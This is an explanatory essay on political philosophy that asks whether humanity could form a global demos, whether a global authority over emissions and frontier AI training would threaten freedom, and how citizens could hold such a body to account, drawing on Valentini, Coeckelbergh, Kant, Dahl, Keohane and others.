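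One common answer to the first question is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whom a decision affects. It descends from the medieval maxim that what touches all should be approved by all, which Edward I included in the writ summoning English bishops and abbots to Parliament in 1295. On climate change, the principle seems to give everyone on Earth a say. A rival answer is that the members of a demos must share an identity and have some concern for one another's fate, which today usually suggests a nation.

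When a decision affects people who do not share an identity, one can try to extend their sense of identity to include everyone affected, or limit the effects to people who already share one, for instance by restricting trade. The second approach is hard for carbon dioxide, because emissions in one country affect the climate everywhere. Neither a shared danger nor a shared identity guarantees that a group can govern itself, because its members may still be too divided to agree.

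Valentini (2014), in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, explains that the all-affected principle also needs limits. If the man you love is deciding whether to marry someone else, his choice affects you deeply but does not entitle you to a vote. She therefore restricts the principle to important interests and to decisions suitable for democratic settlement. Some theorists prefer to give a say only to the people whom a law coerces. This would exclude people who live across the border from a nuclear power station, because it does not coerce them, even though it can matter more to their lives than a seat belt law matters to the drivers who must obey it.

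The political philosopher Thomas Christiano raises a different difficulty. He argues that equal votes are fair when people have roughly equal stakes over time, and that at the global level their stakes are unequal. The Maldives, for example, has more at stake in climate decisions than Britain. Valentini replies that equal respect does not require equal votes, and that people should have a say in proportion to their stakes. Sharman (2025), in *Recognising differentiated affectedness within a global demos*, applies this idea to the UN climate convention, which already gives some highly affected groups, such as Indigenous peoples, better opportunities to take part. She admits that judgments of how much a decision affects people are partly subjective, and treats proportionality as an ideal to work towards rather than a formula.

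Weighting votes by people's stakes in a decision would be harder for AI than for climate change. Bangladesh is clearly more exposed to rising seas than Britain, but people's stakes in an AI decision depend on forecasts about which they disagree. If the main danger is unemployment, workers in some occupations should have more say than others. If it is human extinction, everyone's life is at stake, which supports equal votes. The institution would have to settle much of the question being voted on before it could decide how much say each person should have.

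Boudou's *In Defense of the All-Affected Principle* accepts the principle as the right test of democratic legitimacy but denies that it should lead to a global demos, or world electorate. It favors more modest forms of participation across borders.

### Could humanity function as a people?

List and Koenig-Archibugi think there are good reasons to consider all of humanity a candidate for a demos on global issues, and they focus on whether it could function as one. They define a demos as a group with the right membership that could, in principle, be organised democratically to function as a state-like agent, even if no such state exists yet. The population of a stable democracy easily meets this definition, but a society sliding into civil war, such as Yugoslavia during its breakup, does not.

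To pass, a group needs what they call external coherence, meaning that one can attribute consistent preferences to it by some democratic standard such as majority rule. Their example of how this might fail involves three climate policies and a world population divided into three equal camps.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp 1 | All countries cut emissions | Only rich countries cut | No country cuts |
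| Camp 2 | Only rich countries cut | No country cuts | All countries cut |
| Camp 3 | No country cuts | All countries cut | Only rich countries cut |

Suppose humanity is split into three equal camps over cutting emissions. Two camps prefer cuts by all countries to cuts by rich countries alone, two prefer cuts by rich countries alone to no cuts, and two prefer no cuts to cuts by all. The majority's preferences then form a cycle, so whatever the world did, two-thirds of its people would prefer something else. Such cycles would become more likely with more voters and options if every possible ranking were equally common. Real opinions are not spread so evenly, and researchers have found surprisingly few cycles in practice. However, List and Koenig-Archibugi note that, as far as they know, none of those studies looked at opinion across borders.

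A group also needs internal cohesion. If Camp 2 grew to include more than half of humanity, the cycle would disappear, but the world would be as divided as before and perhaps no easier to coordinate. List and Koenig-Archibugi think cohesion rarely requires people to want the same thing. It depends more on whether they see the issue in the same terms, for example as a choice about how much rich countries should pay. If everyone can place the options along the same line, and likes each option less the further it lies from their favourite, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. All sides can then recognise the middle option as a compromise.

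List and Koenig-Archibugi propose to measure this common understanding by finding the largest part of a group whose preferences fit a single line and dividing it by the size of the whole group. Full agreement on the terms of the debate gives a score of 1. The three equal camps score two-thirds, because any two of them fit a line but all three do not. This is the lowest score any group can get with only three options. The score rises to 0.76 if Camp 2 grows to 52 per cent of the population and the other two camps hold 24 per cent each, although by List and Koenig-Archibugi's account the division is unchanged. They describe their measures as fallible, like a simple diagnostic test for a complicated disease, and the score could mislead in this case.

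List and Koenig-Archibugi study the creation of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide and other atrocities. At the start of the negotiations in the 1990s, one camp of governments wanted a strong, independent court. A second wanted a weak court or none, because it feared that great powers would use the court against weaker states. A third wanted the UN Security Council to control it. List and Koenig-Archibugi infer how each camp ranked its second and third choices and conclude that early votes might have gone in a circle, because whichever option was chosen, a majority would have preferred another.

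Yet in July 1998, after years of meetings, 120 governments voted for a strong court, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. The chair had put together a single package with some concessions, but List and Koenig-Archibugi think persuasion mattered more. Supporters of a strong court made little use of threats or rewards. A coalition of more than 800 campaign groups gave small delegations legal advice and free translations, and told them what other governments were proposing. Most states that had taken no clear position moved towards the supporters of a strong court.

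This is evidence that deliberation across borders can turn a deadlock into a decision, but it is weaker evidence of a global demos. It treats governments as stand-ins for their populations, which List and Koenig-Archibugi acknowledge is a very imperfect assumption. Supporters of a strong court also seem to have won mainly by recruiting undecided states, so the vote shows that agreement among governments grew, not that opponents came to see the issue in the same terms. The United States and China both voted against the court and have stayed outside it. A court can still be useful without them, but a body meant to restrain frontier AI could not do much.

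### Four versions of the objection

The slogan "no demos, no democracy" began in debates about the European Union. Valentini separates four claims people make when they apply it to the whole world. She thinks an ideal is worth pursuing if it is desirable, nobody has shown it is infeasible, and pursuing it would not do too much damage.

The first claim is that global democracy is undesirable because no decisions apply to everyone. Valentini rejects this on every test of membership. Border controls restrict everybody's freedom of movement, international property rules coerce people worldwide, and climate change affects important interests everywhere. The political philosopher David Miller objects that a border only prevents people from doing something and does not force them to act. Valentini replies that the same is true of tax law, which prevents people from keeping part of their income,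 and nobody thinks this exempts tax law from needing democratic justification.

Valentini accepts the second claim, that global democracy is infeasible now, because peoples do not trust one another enough and do not all share a commitment to basic individual rights. Limiting the institution to one subject would not help. She imagines a democratic Global Climate Management Organization that votes to make polluters pay and orders the United States to take in millions of people from Bangladesh and the Maldives. Such a vote is almost unthinkable, and the United States would almost certainly ignore it. Opinion has probably not shifted in favour of global democracy since then. *Whither global democracy?* (2025) describes a backlash against globalisation that has eroded faith in strong global institutions.

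The lack of a demos may explain less of her example than she suggests, though. A government could ignore the order because its citizens feel no tie to Bangladeshis, or because nobody can make it obey. The first problem calls for trust and the second for enforcement, and an institution could have either without the other.

Some sceptics go further and claim that a global demos could never exist. They argue first that solidarity stops at national borders. Valentini doubts that democracy needs much solidarity, since citizens of large countries are mostly strangers, and she thinks an unemployed Spaniard may well feel closer to an unemployed American than to a Spanish banker. Sceptics also argue that the world is too diverse. Valentini points to Canada and India as diverse federations that have lasted, but concedes that the world is far larger than either. Finally, sceptics argue that no voter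 could follow global politics. Valentini replies that voters can barely follow national politics, and cope by relying on parties to follow much of it for them. Global parties do not exist, but she sees nothing that rules them out.

The last claim is a moral objection to creating a world democracy. A people may form only by struggling against a ruler it does not control, so a world tyranny would have to come first. Valentini developed this argument from remarks by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and knew of nobody who had made it explicitly. She answers that tyranny need not come first, because communities have also joined together for protection from one another, and institutions could become democratic piece by piece.

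Her replies succeed against people who want to abandon the ideal, but her standard is weak, because she requires only that nobody has proved the ideal impossible. She defends this standard with the example of abolishing slavery, which was worth pursuing long before anyone could show how to achieve it. But the case for a common authority over AI rests partly on dangers that some developers expect within a few years. If a global demos is at best a distant prospect, an authority created in time to deal with those dangers would have to begin without one.

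### Power as well as membership

The political theorist Macdonald, in *Democratizing Global ‘Bodies Politic’*, thinks this debate has focused too much on the demos. She argues that a democratic unit also needs public power, which consists of the officials, money, expertise and technology that carry out decisions. She compares the demos to a mind and public power to a body. A person's body carries out her decisions but also limits what she can do, and public power does the same for a political community. If a world parliament voted to halt an AI project, the vote would have no effect unless an institution under its control could find the data centre and switch it off.

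Macdonald argues that a demos can build the institutions it needs only if it understands the problem, works out which institutions would solve it and knows how to create them. A small community with a simple problem may manage this, but she does not believe a global electorate could design an entire system of government from nothing. Jean-Jacques Rousseau faced the same difficulty in his theory of the social contract and resorted to an almost divine lawgiver.

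In practice, Macdonald argues, power usually comes first and people gain control of it later. Her example, taken from John Dewey, is the English royal courts. Twelfth-century kings took cases away from feudal and local courts to increase their own income and prestige. This created a justice system that could serve the wider public, and the public gained more control over it in the following centuries. Macdonald suggests that people could likewise identify the international organisations, multinational companies and global supply chains that already have power over them, and try to bring each one under the control of those it affects.

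Applied to AI, her approach would start with the companies that train frontier models and the governments that host them, since they can already stop a training run. This seems more practical than waiting for humanity to become a people. But the process took centuries in England, and for much of that time the courts served the king. Critics of world government fear the same sequence, in which an institution gains power long before it comes under control.

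Macdonald proposes many institutions rather than a single agent, each answering to its own demos, with no supreme authority over them. One person would belong to several of these demoi. Elections would often be unworkable because these groups would overlap and shift and their members would have unequal stakes, so people would need other ways to hold the institutions to account. She concedes that the institutions' powers would overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, making it harder to know whom to blame.

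The discursive dilemma could also arise among the institutions. A scientific panel might find an AI system dangerous, an inspectorate might report that a ban would work, and a council of governments might decline to impose one. Each body could have good reasons by its own standards and answer properly to its own members, but none would be responsible for resolving the contradiction.

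## Would a global authority cost people their freedom?

Suppose a global authority orders a country to cut its carbon dioxide emissions from 100 million tonnes a year to 60 million or less within ten years, or forbids its companies to train any AI model with more than a certain amount of computing power. The country's government voted against the limit but must obey it. Who has lost freedom, and how much, depends on what "freedom" means.

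### One limit, three kinds of freedom

Negative freedom is the absence of interference by others, and both limits take some of it away. The government can choose how to meet the emissions limit, but eventually a power company will be unable to burn coal, or a driver will be unable to use an old car. The AI limit interferes with far fewer people, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. Limits can also protect negative freedom. If emissions that flood a farm count as interference with the farmer, restricting the power company makes the farmer freer.

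Positive freedom has two common meanings. In the first, people are free if they act on decisions they have made for themselves. A country is free in this sense if it sets its own limit after an open debate, and less free if the limit comes from outside, unless it had a real part in the decision. In the second, people are free if they are really able to live a life they have reason to value. A family lacks this freedom if it may legally move away from a rising sea but cannot afford to, and a limit on emissions might give it some.

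Non-domination means not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power, whether or not that person uses it. Philosophers often illustrate it with a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave has much negative freedom, but the master could take it away at any time. On this view, the limit of 60 million tonnes matters less than who can change it. If officials can lower it to 40 million whenever they like, and nobody can challenge them, they dominate the country even if they never change it. A stricter limit might leave people freer if it were set under rules they could contest.

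### The Green Leviathan

Coeckelbergh's book about the Green Leviathan opens with a story, retold in Ritter's review, about an eco-terrorist who leaves prison after twenty years. He is delighted to find that his side has won, humanity has survived and the world is green. But smart technologies control and manipulate everyone's behaviour to prevent a climate catastrophe, so the world outside is like a much larger prison.

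The argument for such a regime, modeled on Hobbes's, is that an authoritarian ruler is a necessary evil because states and individuals would otherwise wreck the planet. In his 2023 essay, Coeckelbergh adds a second argument from Dostoyevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov*. The Grand Inquisitor, a churchman, argues that free will is a burden and that the Church should relieve people of it. In Coeckelbergh's version, an AI takes the Inquisitor's place and rules humans to stop them from destroying the planet.

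The two arguments justify different amounts of power. A ruler who relied on an emergency would need another excuse once it ended. The Inquisitor claims that people are unfit for freedom, which would be no less true after emissions had fallen to zero. That claim would also justify control over any other subject on which people choose badly.

Coeckelbergh uses the scenario, which he calls science fiction, to present a dilemma between a libertarian society, which keeps its negative freedom but does little about climate change, and an authoritarian one, which deals with climate change but destroys freedom. He writes only that authoritarian rule "might" solve the crisis. If it would not, people would give up their freedom without solving the crisis, and there would be no dilemma.

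### Do authoritarian governments do better on climate?

Comparisons of existing countries give little support to the idea that democratic freedoms hinder climate action. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. Democracies made stronger commitments, for example by ratifying treaties, but the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous. Marina Povitkina (2018), in *The Limits of Democracy in Tackling Climate Change*, used data on 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 and found that more democratic countries emitted less carbon dioxide where corruption was low, but did no better than authoritarian states where it was high.

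Neither study shows that democracy is enough to solve the problem, and both rest on statistical comparisons between countries that differ in many other ways. But the case for a Green Leviathan depends on authoritarian states doing clearly better than democracies, and they do not. China, the usual example, builds more wind and solar power than any other country and also burns more than half of the world's coal. An autocrat who can ignore voters who hate fuel taxes can also ignore people whose homes flood. He also depends on officials who have reasons to report good figures, and there is no free press to expose false ones.

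These comparisons are limited evidence about a world ruler, because national autocrats, like democracies, can leave the cuts to other countries, and a ruler of the whole planet could not. But that advantage comes from ruling everywhere, so a democratic authority with the same reach would have it too. The Green Leviathan adds the power to ignore the people it rules, which is the part of the proposal with the weakest evidence behind it.

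### Nudging people instead of ordering them

A government that has to cut emissions from 100 million tonnes to 60 million could try to make some of that cut without forbidding anything. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this nudging. A nudge changes the setting in which people choose, their "choice architecture", without removing any options. A supermarket might put food with a small carbon footprint where shoppers see it first. AI makes the method more powerful, since software that already recommends products on Amazon could recommend greener ones. Thaler and Sunstein call their view libertarian paternalism because it steers people towards what is good for them but leaves them free to refuse.

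Coeckelbergh accepts that nudging preserves freedom of choice but objects to it on grounds of self-mastery, an argument he develops most fully in his 2020 paper. The nudger claims to know what people's better, more rational selves would want, and exploits their biases to steer them towards it without involving their capacity to reason about it. Coeckelbergh thinks such covert manipulation arguably has no place in a liberal democracy.

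A defender can answer that somebody has to arrange the shelves and that no arrangement is neutral. This answer works well for supermarkets, where a shopper can see the shelf and walk past it. It is weaker for an AI system that learns each person's habits and adjusts what they see, because they may not know it is doing so. A republican, in the sense of someone who understands freedom as non-domination, would also ask who controls the system and whether anyone could stop them.

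Coeckelbergh does not rule out nudging, however. He asks what a society should do if it fails to persuade people by argument, and calls this a tricky problem. In 2023 he wrote that a combination of coercion and nudging seems necessary. For AI, the combination would have to be mostly coercion, because changing the order in which options are listed will not dissuade a company about to spend billions of dollars on a training run.

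### Does a broader idea of freedom help?

Coeckelbergh offers two ways out of the dilemma. The first is the European compromise between regulation and freedom, though he admits that deciding how much freedom is "enough" is very hard in a democracy and even harder across the world's political cultures. The second is to redefine freedom. He adopts the capabilities approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who measure freedom by what people are actually able to do and be, such as living a long life, living with others and taking part in politics.

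On this definition, the limit of 60 million tonnes could increase freedom overall. A driver who has to give up her car loses one option, but she may gain a usable bus service, cleaner air and a lower risk of flooding in her town. Ritter explains that institutions then look more like a means for people to develop themselves than a necessary evil, so a policy may limit negative freedom through taxes or trade rules. He approvingly quotes Coeckelbergh's advice to broaden our notion of freedom before others destroy it.

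Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher whose 1958 lecture made the distinction between negative and positive liberty famous, would have said that the driver has lost some freedom. He thought it could be right to give up some liberty for justice or equality, but he insisted on calling it a loss. He also feared that rulers would use positive freedom to coerce people in the name of their "real" selves, which is close to Coeckelbergh's complaint about nudging. An authority that defined flourishing for everyone could likewise claim to know what people really want better than they do.

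The capabilities approach has a partial defence, because political participation is one of the capabilities. A Green Leviathan that kept everyone healthy, housed and safe from floods, but gave them no say, would fail Coeckelbergh's definition of freedom as well as Berlin's. Coeckelbergh wants citizens to negotiate democratically how to weigh the driver's loss against the gains to others. That gives her a voice in the decision and perhaps a reason to accept it. She may still be outvoted and lose the use of her car, however that loss is described.

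Other redefinitions carry more risk. *Freiheit neu vorstellen* proposes defining freedom as self-directing political agency that is "ecologically attuned". If only attuned choices count as free, stopping someone from polluting doesn't reduce their freedom, so their loss is no longer counted even though nothing has made up for it.

Ritter, reviewing Coeckelbergh's book, finds its perspective extremely valuable but notes that it gives no specific instructions, and asks whether strong, democratic institutions with global reach are geopolitically possible. In another review, *Zelený Leviathan aneb Poetika politické svobody*, Horyna remarks that the book's task is very ambitious for its length. The broader idea of freedom explains why a limit might be worth having, but it does little to reassure someone who thinks the body imposing the limit would become a tyrant.

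### Despotism, civil war and nowhere to go

Immanuel Kant gave this fear its best-known form. He thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so a world monarchy would have to rule by fear. This "soulless despotism" would crush "the germs of goodness" and finally collapse into anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant worried about both an all-powerful government and a powerless one. The emissions limit shows how a powerless authority could become an all-powerful one. Suppose distant officials set a figure that makes no sense in a particular valley, and the people there ignore it. The authority can let the limit lapse, or it can send more inspectors and impose harsher penalties on people who already resent it.

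Kant objected to a monarchy, especially one that a single power created by overrunning the rest. Koenig-Archibugi complains that some leading theorists have dismissed the world state merely by citing him. But the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr extended the worry to any world government, including a well-meant one. He argued that without deeper social unity than the world had in the mid-twentieth century, such a government could hold together only by authoritarian means. His objection still stands if people around the world do not yet trust one another enough to accept majority decisions.

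Hannah Arendt, who fled Nazi Germany in 1933, called a world government "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny". She feared a single power with all the means of violence and no other sovereign to check it. She did not think elections would remove the danger. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she warned that a highly organised humanity might one day conclude democratically that it would be better off without some of its members.

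Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism in international relations, expected world government to lead to war before it led to tyranny. He wrote that the prospect of it would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". States will entrust their safety to a central body only if it is strong enough to protect them from one another. But the stronger it is, the more each state stands to gain by controlling it, and to lose if a rival does. Waltz also expected such a body to pursue its own organisational interests, as national governments do. His argument applies rather well to AI. The United States and China would both know that an office deciding who could train the most capable models was among the most valuable things to capture.

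The last classic fear is that people would have nowhere to flee. The historian Edward Gibbon observed in the eighteenth century that because the Roman Empire filled the known world, it became "a safe and dreary prison" for an emperor's enemies. In the divided Europe of Gibbon's day, a dissident could cross a border. Refuge abroad also helps people who stay at home, since exiles can publish what others dare not say, and a government that loses its doctors and engineers has a reason to treat its people better.

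Fleeing to another country doesn't protect everyone, because many people under repressive governments cannot leave, and many who do find that no country will admit them. A global authority that only limited emissions or training runs would leave dissidents as free as before to seek asylum, though energy companies and AI developers could no longer escape the rules by moving. The fear of losing freedom is strongest for an authority that also controls police, borders or the press.

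### Could AI make a tyranny permanent?

Tyrannies have usually ended in one of a few ways. Foreign armies defeated Hitler, and Tanzania's army drove out Idi Amin in 1979. Spain became a democracy after Franco died. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces let some 70,000 demonstrators march instead of firing on them. Many of the demonstrators had seen on West German television how people lived across the border.

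A world regime would face no threat of foreign invasion, and its subjects would have no freer country to envy. Its rulers would still die and its soldiers might still refuse orders, but AI could weaken these limits too. East Germany's secret police used about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants to watch 16 million people, and the state still collapsed. AI systems could read everybody's messages at little cost. Automated weapons would fire on a crowd when ordered to, and an AI that kept carrying out a ruler's policies after the ruler died would prevent a succession crisis. If all of this worked, a bad regime might last as long as civilisation did. Even a small chance of that would weigh heavily against benefits that another generation could obtain another way.

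Some arguments for a global authority lead toward more control than any regime has ever had. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for signs that someone is preparing a catastrophe. He recognizes that a despot could use it. Nobody knows whether this much control would work, because it has never been tried, elites quarrel, and complicated systems fail.

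The limit on training runs needs much less than this. Today's largest runs take place in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors can find those without listening to anyone's conversations. But developers keep learning to get the same abilities from less computing power. To keep preventing a given danger, the authority would have to cover smaller and smaller machines, and might end up inspecting universities and then homes. An emissions limit could expand similarly, from power stations to what people eat and how far they travel.

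Permanent tyranny could also arise without a global authority. A government or company far ahead of the others in AI might gain worldwide control without a treaty or a vote, and a limit on the largest training runs could make that less likely. The risk of tyranny is therefore a reason to be very careful about giving any body the power to surveil people and use force, not a reason to prefer having no limits.

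### Dividing the power

Federalists reply to Kant and Arendt that a world government need not hold all the power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several such proposals. The philosopher Thomas Pogge would give a world government final authority in some areas, with the means to enforce its laws, and leave the rest to states. Debra Satz calls the choice between today's state system and an all-powerful world state a false dilemma. Wendt, who thinks a world state is inevitable, says it could leave culture, the economy and local politics to others, and would not even have to abolish national armies.

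The philosopher John Rawls followed Kant in rejecting world government, predicting that it would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife. But he meant a unified regime with the powers that central governments normally have, so his prediction does not cover a body whose only power is to limit emissions. In a federal system, a dissident could appeal to the world authority against her own government, or to her government against the world authority. This could leave her safer than she is now, since governments commit many of the worst violations of their own citizens' rights.

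Federalism is a weaker answer to Waltz's objection. If states keep their armies, they can resist a world tyrant, but they can also defy the emissions limit or fight over who sets it. Taking the armies away would solve that problem but bring back the one Arendt raised. Divided powers also tend to shift. An authority with the right to limit emissions has a reason to involve itself in energy, farming, housing and transport, which are a large part of what any government does. The political theorist Michael Walzer worries that a global state would leave too little room for the world's cultures and religions, some of which survive only by keeping their distance from others. The power to limit AI is easier to confine, at least while the largest training runs remain so rare and big. Constitutional safeguards can slow the shift of powers if people are willing to defend them.

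### People who already have masters

The arguments so far assume that people already have the freedom a global authority might take away. Republican philosophers question that assumption. Philip Pettit, who did the most to revive the ideal of non-domination, wants every people to have a government that does not dominate it, within an international order that does not dominate it either. Powerful states, corporations, churches, terrorist movements and very rich individuals can all violate the second condition. They may do so through coercion, deception or simply keeping watch on people, which Pettit calls invigilation.

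A small country may depend on a foreign company's AI for its hospitals and tax office. If the company can change or withdraw the system as it likes, it has arbitrary power over the country's citizens, however well it behaves. A global rule that the company had to obey would reduce that power. The idea of arbitrary power applies less well to emissions, because no single polluter has such power over the island nation of Tuvalu, and the millions who together threaten it don't act as one agent. Cécile Laborde's idea of systemic domination fits better. It concerns how strong states entrench their position over weak ones through unfair international structures, for example in trade.

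Some republican theorists conclude that domestic democracy is not enough. James Bohman describes existing democracies as "a thousand tiny fortresses" whose citizens dominate outsiders. A large democracy that voted to go on emitting, or to let its companies build dangerous AI, would be governing itself but also deciding what happens to people elsewhere who had no vote. Nancy Kokaz argues that republican theory cannot dismiss a global republic, because local communities may need a state strong enough to protect them from global capitalism.

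Pettit himself does not go so far. He thinks a world state is infeasible and that outsiders should not bypass a state that is effective and represents its people. He would rather develop international agencies in which states settle their differences by appealing to reasons they can share, and encourage weaker states to form blocs against stronger ones. He considers such agencies less threatening than powerful states are. Laborde is warier of them, including the International Monetary Fund, the World Trade Organization and the World Bank.

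So republicans who share one ideal of freedom recommend quite different institutions. Ronzoni (2017), in *Republicanism and Global Institutions*, explains this by separating three aims that a republican should have:

- to avoid an excessive concentration of power
- to bring informal, unequal power under the control of institutions
- to encourage an active and vigilant citizenry

The limit on AI training shows how these aims conflict. An AI company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another, so controlling its informal power requires an authority that covers every country. But that authority concentrates power, which goes against republicans' first aim. They could divide that power among several bodies with overlapping duties, but citizens would then find it harder to see who was responsible and whom to watch. Small political communities are easier to watch but the least able to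 control a global company. Ronzoni notes that earlier republicans disagreed about size. Rousseau wanted small states in which people could really govern themselves, while James Madison wanted a large federation in which no faction could easily dominate the rest.

Ronzoni concludes that we cannot decide from non-domination alone whether to keep a world of states, replace it with a cosmopolitan order or try something else. The three aims have to be balanced. In a note, she sees a modest case for small steps, because people can reverse an experiment that goes wrong. By that standard, a limit on the largest training runs is a better first experiment than a world parliament, as long as the states that agreed to it can still change or end it. But such a limit may also be too modest, because a cautious experiment takes time and some of the people building frontier AI think there is little time left.

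Koenig-Archibugi adds that how well each institution would serve the three aims is an empirical question that philosophy cannot settle. Vigilance is the clearest case. An authority over emissions or AI would threaten freedom less if the people under it could find out what it was doing and make it stop, but a theory of freedom cannot show whether they would succeed.

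## Can citizens hold a body above the state to account?

Suppose an international inspectorate must enforce the limit on AI training runs. One year a large company exceeds the limit and the inspectorate does nothing. Holding the inspectorate to account requires four things. The first is a standard, which here is its duty to enforce the limit. The second is information for people outside the inspectorate, such as the inspection reports. The third is someone with a recognised right to judge whether the inspectorate failed. The fourth is a sanction, such as dismissing the director or cutting the budget.

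Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish accountability from checks and balances, which can stop a decision before it takes effect. An American president's veto is a check, while impeachment is a form of accountability because it punishes something already done. The fear of punishment can restrain officials in advance, but dismissing a global authority's director after an AI catastrophe would not undo the harm. An authority over very dangerous technology would therefore need checks too, perhaps a second body that had to approve the largest training runs.

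It also matters who judges the officials. Grant and Keohane describe two models. Under delegation, officials answer to whoever gave them their power, and under participation, to the people their decisions affect. In a national democracy, voters belong to both groups, so an election satisfies both models. Above the state, the two groups differ. Governments created the World Bank, and the largest financial powers control its board. Grant and Keohane report that senior officials who badly antagonise the US government, such as the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, have to resign. This is how accountability should work under the delegation model, but it doesn't help a farmer who loses land to a reservoir that the Bank paid for.

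### From the voter to the secretariat

Citizens usually influence the inspectorate through their own governments. Voters elect a parliament, which supervises a minister. The minister instructs a delegate, who sits on a council with delegates from other countries. The council oversees the secretariat, the inspectorate's permanent staff.

| Link | How control should work | Where it weakens |
|---|---|---|
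| Voters to parliament | Voters can remove members at the next election | One vote covers every subject, and few people will cast it over a foreign inspectorate |
| Parliament to minister | Parliament can question the minister and reject a treaty | The minister knows more about the negotiations, and parliament often has to take or leave the finished text |
| Minister to delegate | The minister gives instructions and can recall the delegate | Delegates need room to bargain, often in private |
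| Delegate to secretariat | The council appoints the director and sets the budget | Each delegate is one among many, and the staff know more than the council |

Suppose a Danish voter wants the inspectorate to punish the company. Her minister agrees and the delegate votes for a penalty, but the other countries outvote Denmark. At the next election she can vote against the minister who did what she wanted, but not against the ministers who opposed him. If the council needed unanimity, Denmark could at least block decisions she opposed. A supranational institution is useful because it can bind a state that disagrees, but that power also reduces what voters can achieve by changing their own government.

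Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, point out that this problem already exists within states. Officials in any modern state make many decisions that no voter has considered, and at some point the influence of the popular will becomes "merely nominal". A global institution adds more steps between voters and decisions. People in a dictatorship lack democratic control even over their own government. Requiring the consent of democratic governments would not help them, and because democracies tend to be richer, it could make an institution more responsive to rich countries at the expense of the world's poorest people.

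### Dahl's argument

Robert Dahl thought the chain was too long to repair. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), he argued that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". In *On Democracy* (1998), he begins with the most hopeful precedent. City-states such as Athens and Venice lost their independence to larger states, yet democracy survived and grew because people democratised those states. Perhaps they could now do the same for international organisations.

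Dahl regretfully calls this too optimistic. Even in old democracies, citizens find it extremely difficult to control foreign policy. To control international decisions as well as they control national ones, they would need comparable opportunities to take part and would have to be about as interested in them. Political leaders and the media would have to debate the alternatives in a way that held the public's attention. Parties or individuals would have to compete for international office, and the winners would have to control the international bureaucracy about as well as national politicians control theirs.

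A global body would also have trouble representing citizens equally. If every country has one vote, a citizen of Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has more than 100,000 times the weight of a citizen of India. If every person counts equally, a world parliament of 1,000 members would have one member for about every eight million people, more than the population of Denmark. Any compromise that small countries accept will deny equality to the citizens of large ones. Federal states accept similar compromises, but Dahl expects more strain where people lack a common identity, especially when a decision puts the heaviest burden on one region or country. He thinks a political culture that could withstand that strain might take generations to develop.

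He thinks international organisations are highly unlikely to meet all these conditions. He expects ministers, diplomats, officials and business leaders to mostly bargain with one another, while democratic processes at best set the outer limits of that bargaining. To call this democratic, he writes, "would be to rob the term of all meaning".

The argument is persuasive about global elections, but it does not show that states should do without international organisations, or that all such organisations are equally hard to control. An inspectorate that can be questioned, sued and denied funding is better than one that cannot, even if neither is democratic.

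### Courts and central banks

Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?*, thinks critics compare international organisations with an ideal that no country has achieved. Real voters have little time for politics and ignore most issues. Real democracies respond by giving many decisions to people whom voters cannot easily remove. Moravcsik offers three reasons for this:

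- Some decisions need expertise. Few people would want a referendum on whether a medicine is safe.
- Majorities can mistreat minorities, so constitutional courts protect rights even against popular laws.
- A small group with a lot at stake often defeats a large group whose members each have little at stake. Producers who want tariffs, for example, tend to lobby harder than the consumers who pay for them.

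He proposes asking whether established democracies generally insulate similar decisions from voters, and whether their reasons also apply to the international body. By this test, he finds the European Union well within the normal range, but warns against assuming the same is true elsewhere.

Some of the AI inspectorate's work would pass the test. Measuring how much computing power a company has used is a technical job, similar to ones national regulators do. Deciding how much risk humanity should accept for the sake of faster medical research is different, because although experts can estimate the risk, politicians in a democracy normally have to defend such a choice in public.

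The comparison also leaves out how a democracy can take delegated power back. The US Congress could change the Federal Reserve's mandate by passing an ordinary law. Amending the UN Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A national central bank may be as independent from day to day as an international agency, but it is usually much easier to reform.

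Another reply to Dahl uses his own concept of "polyarchy", his word for real political systems that allow a good deal of participation and opposition but fall short of ideal democracy. *Can International Organisations Be Democratic?*, a reassessment of his chapter of nearly the same title, argues that international organisations can be polyarchies too. Its main example is the UN, whose General Assembly gives every state an equal say and whose meetings include many non-state groups. But this equality is between states, some of which allow no opposition at home. The UN is also most inclusive in the Assembly, which can rarely make binding decisions.

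### Seven ways to hold power to account

If world elections are out of reach, there are other ways to hold power to account. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, an earlier paper by Keohane, lists eight mechanisms found in democratic societies, not all of them democratic. Grant and Keohane describe seven mechanisms that already operate in world politics, leaving out elections as irrelevant to present global institutions.

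| Mechanism | Who applies it | What it can cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the organisation | A post or promotion | Everyone outside the organisation |
| Supervisory | Member states | Office, or freedom to act | People whose government is weak or undemocratic |
| Fiscal | Funders | Part of the budget | People who contribute no money |
| Legal | Courts | Authority, or criminal penalties | Whether a lawful policy is wise |
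| Market | Investors and consumers | Capital or sales | People with little to invest or spend |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Cooperation | The general public |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige | Any power to make the organisation stop |

None of the seven gives people an equal vote. The first four rely mainly on delegation and the other three on participation, but the participants may be bondholders or rival campaign groups.

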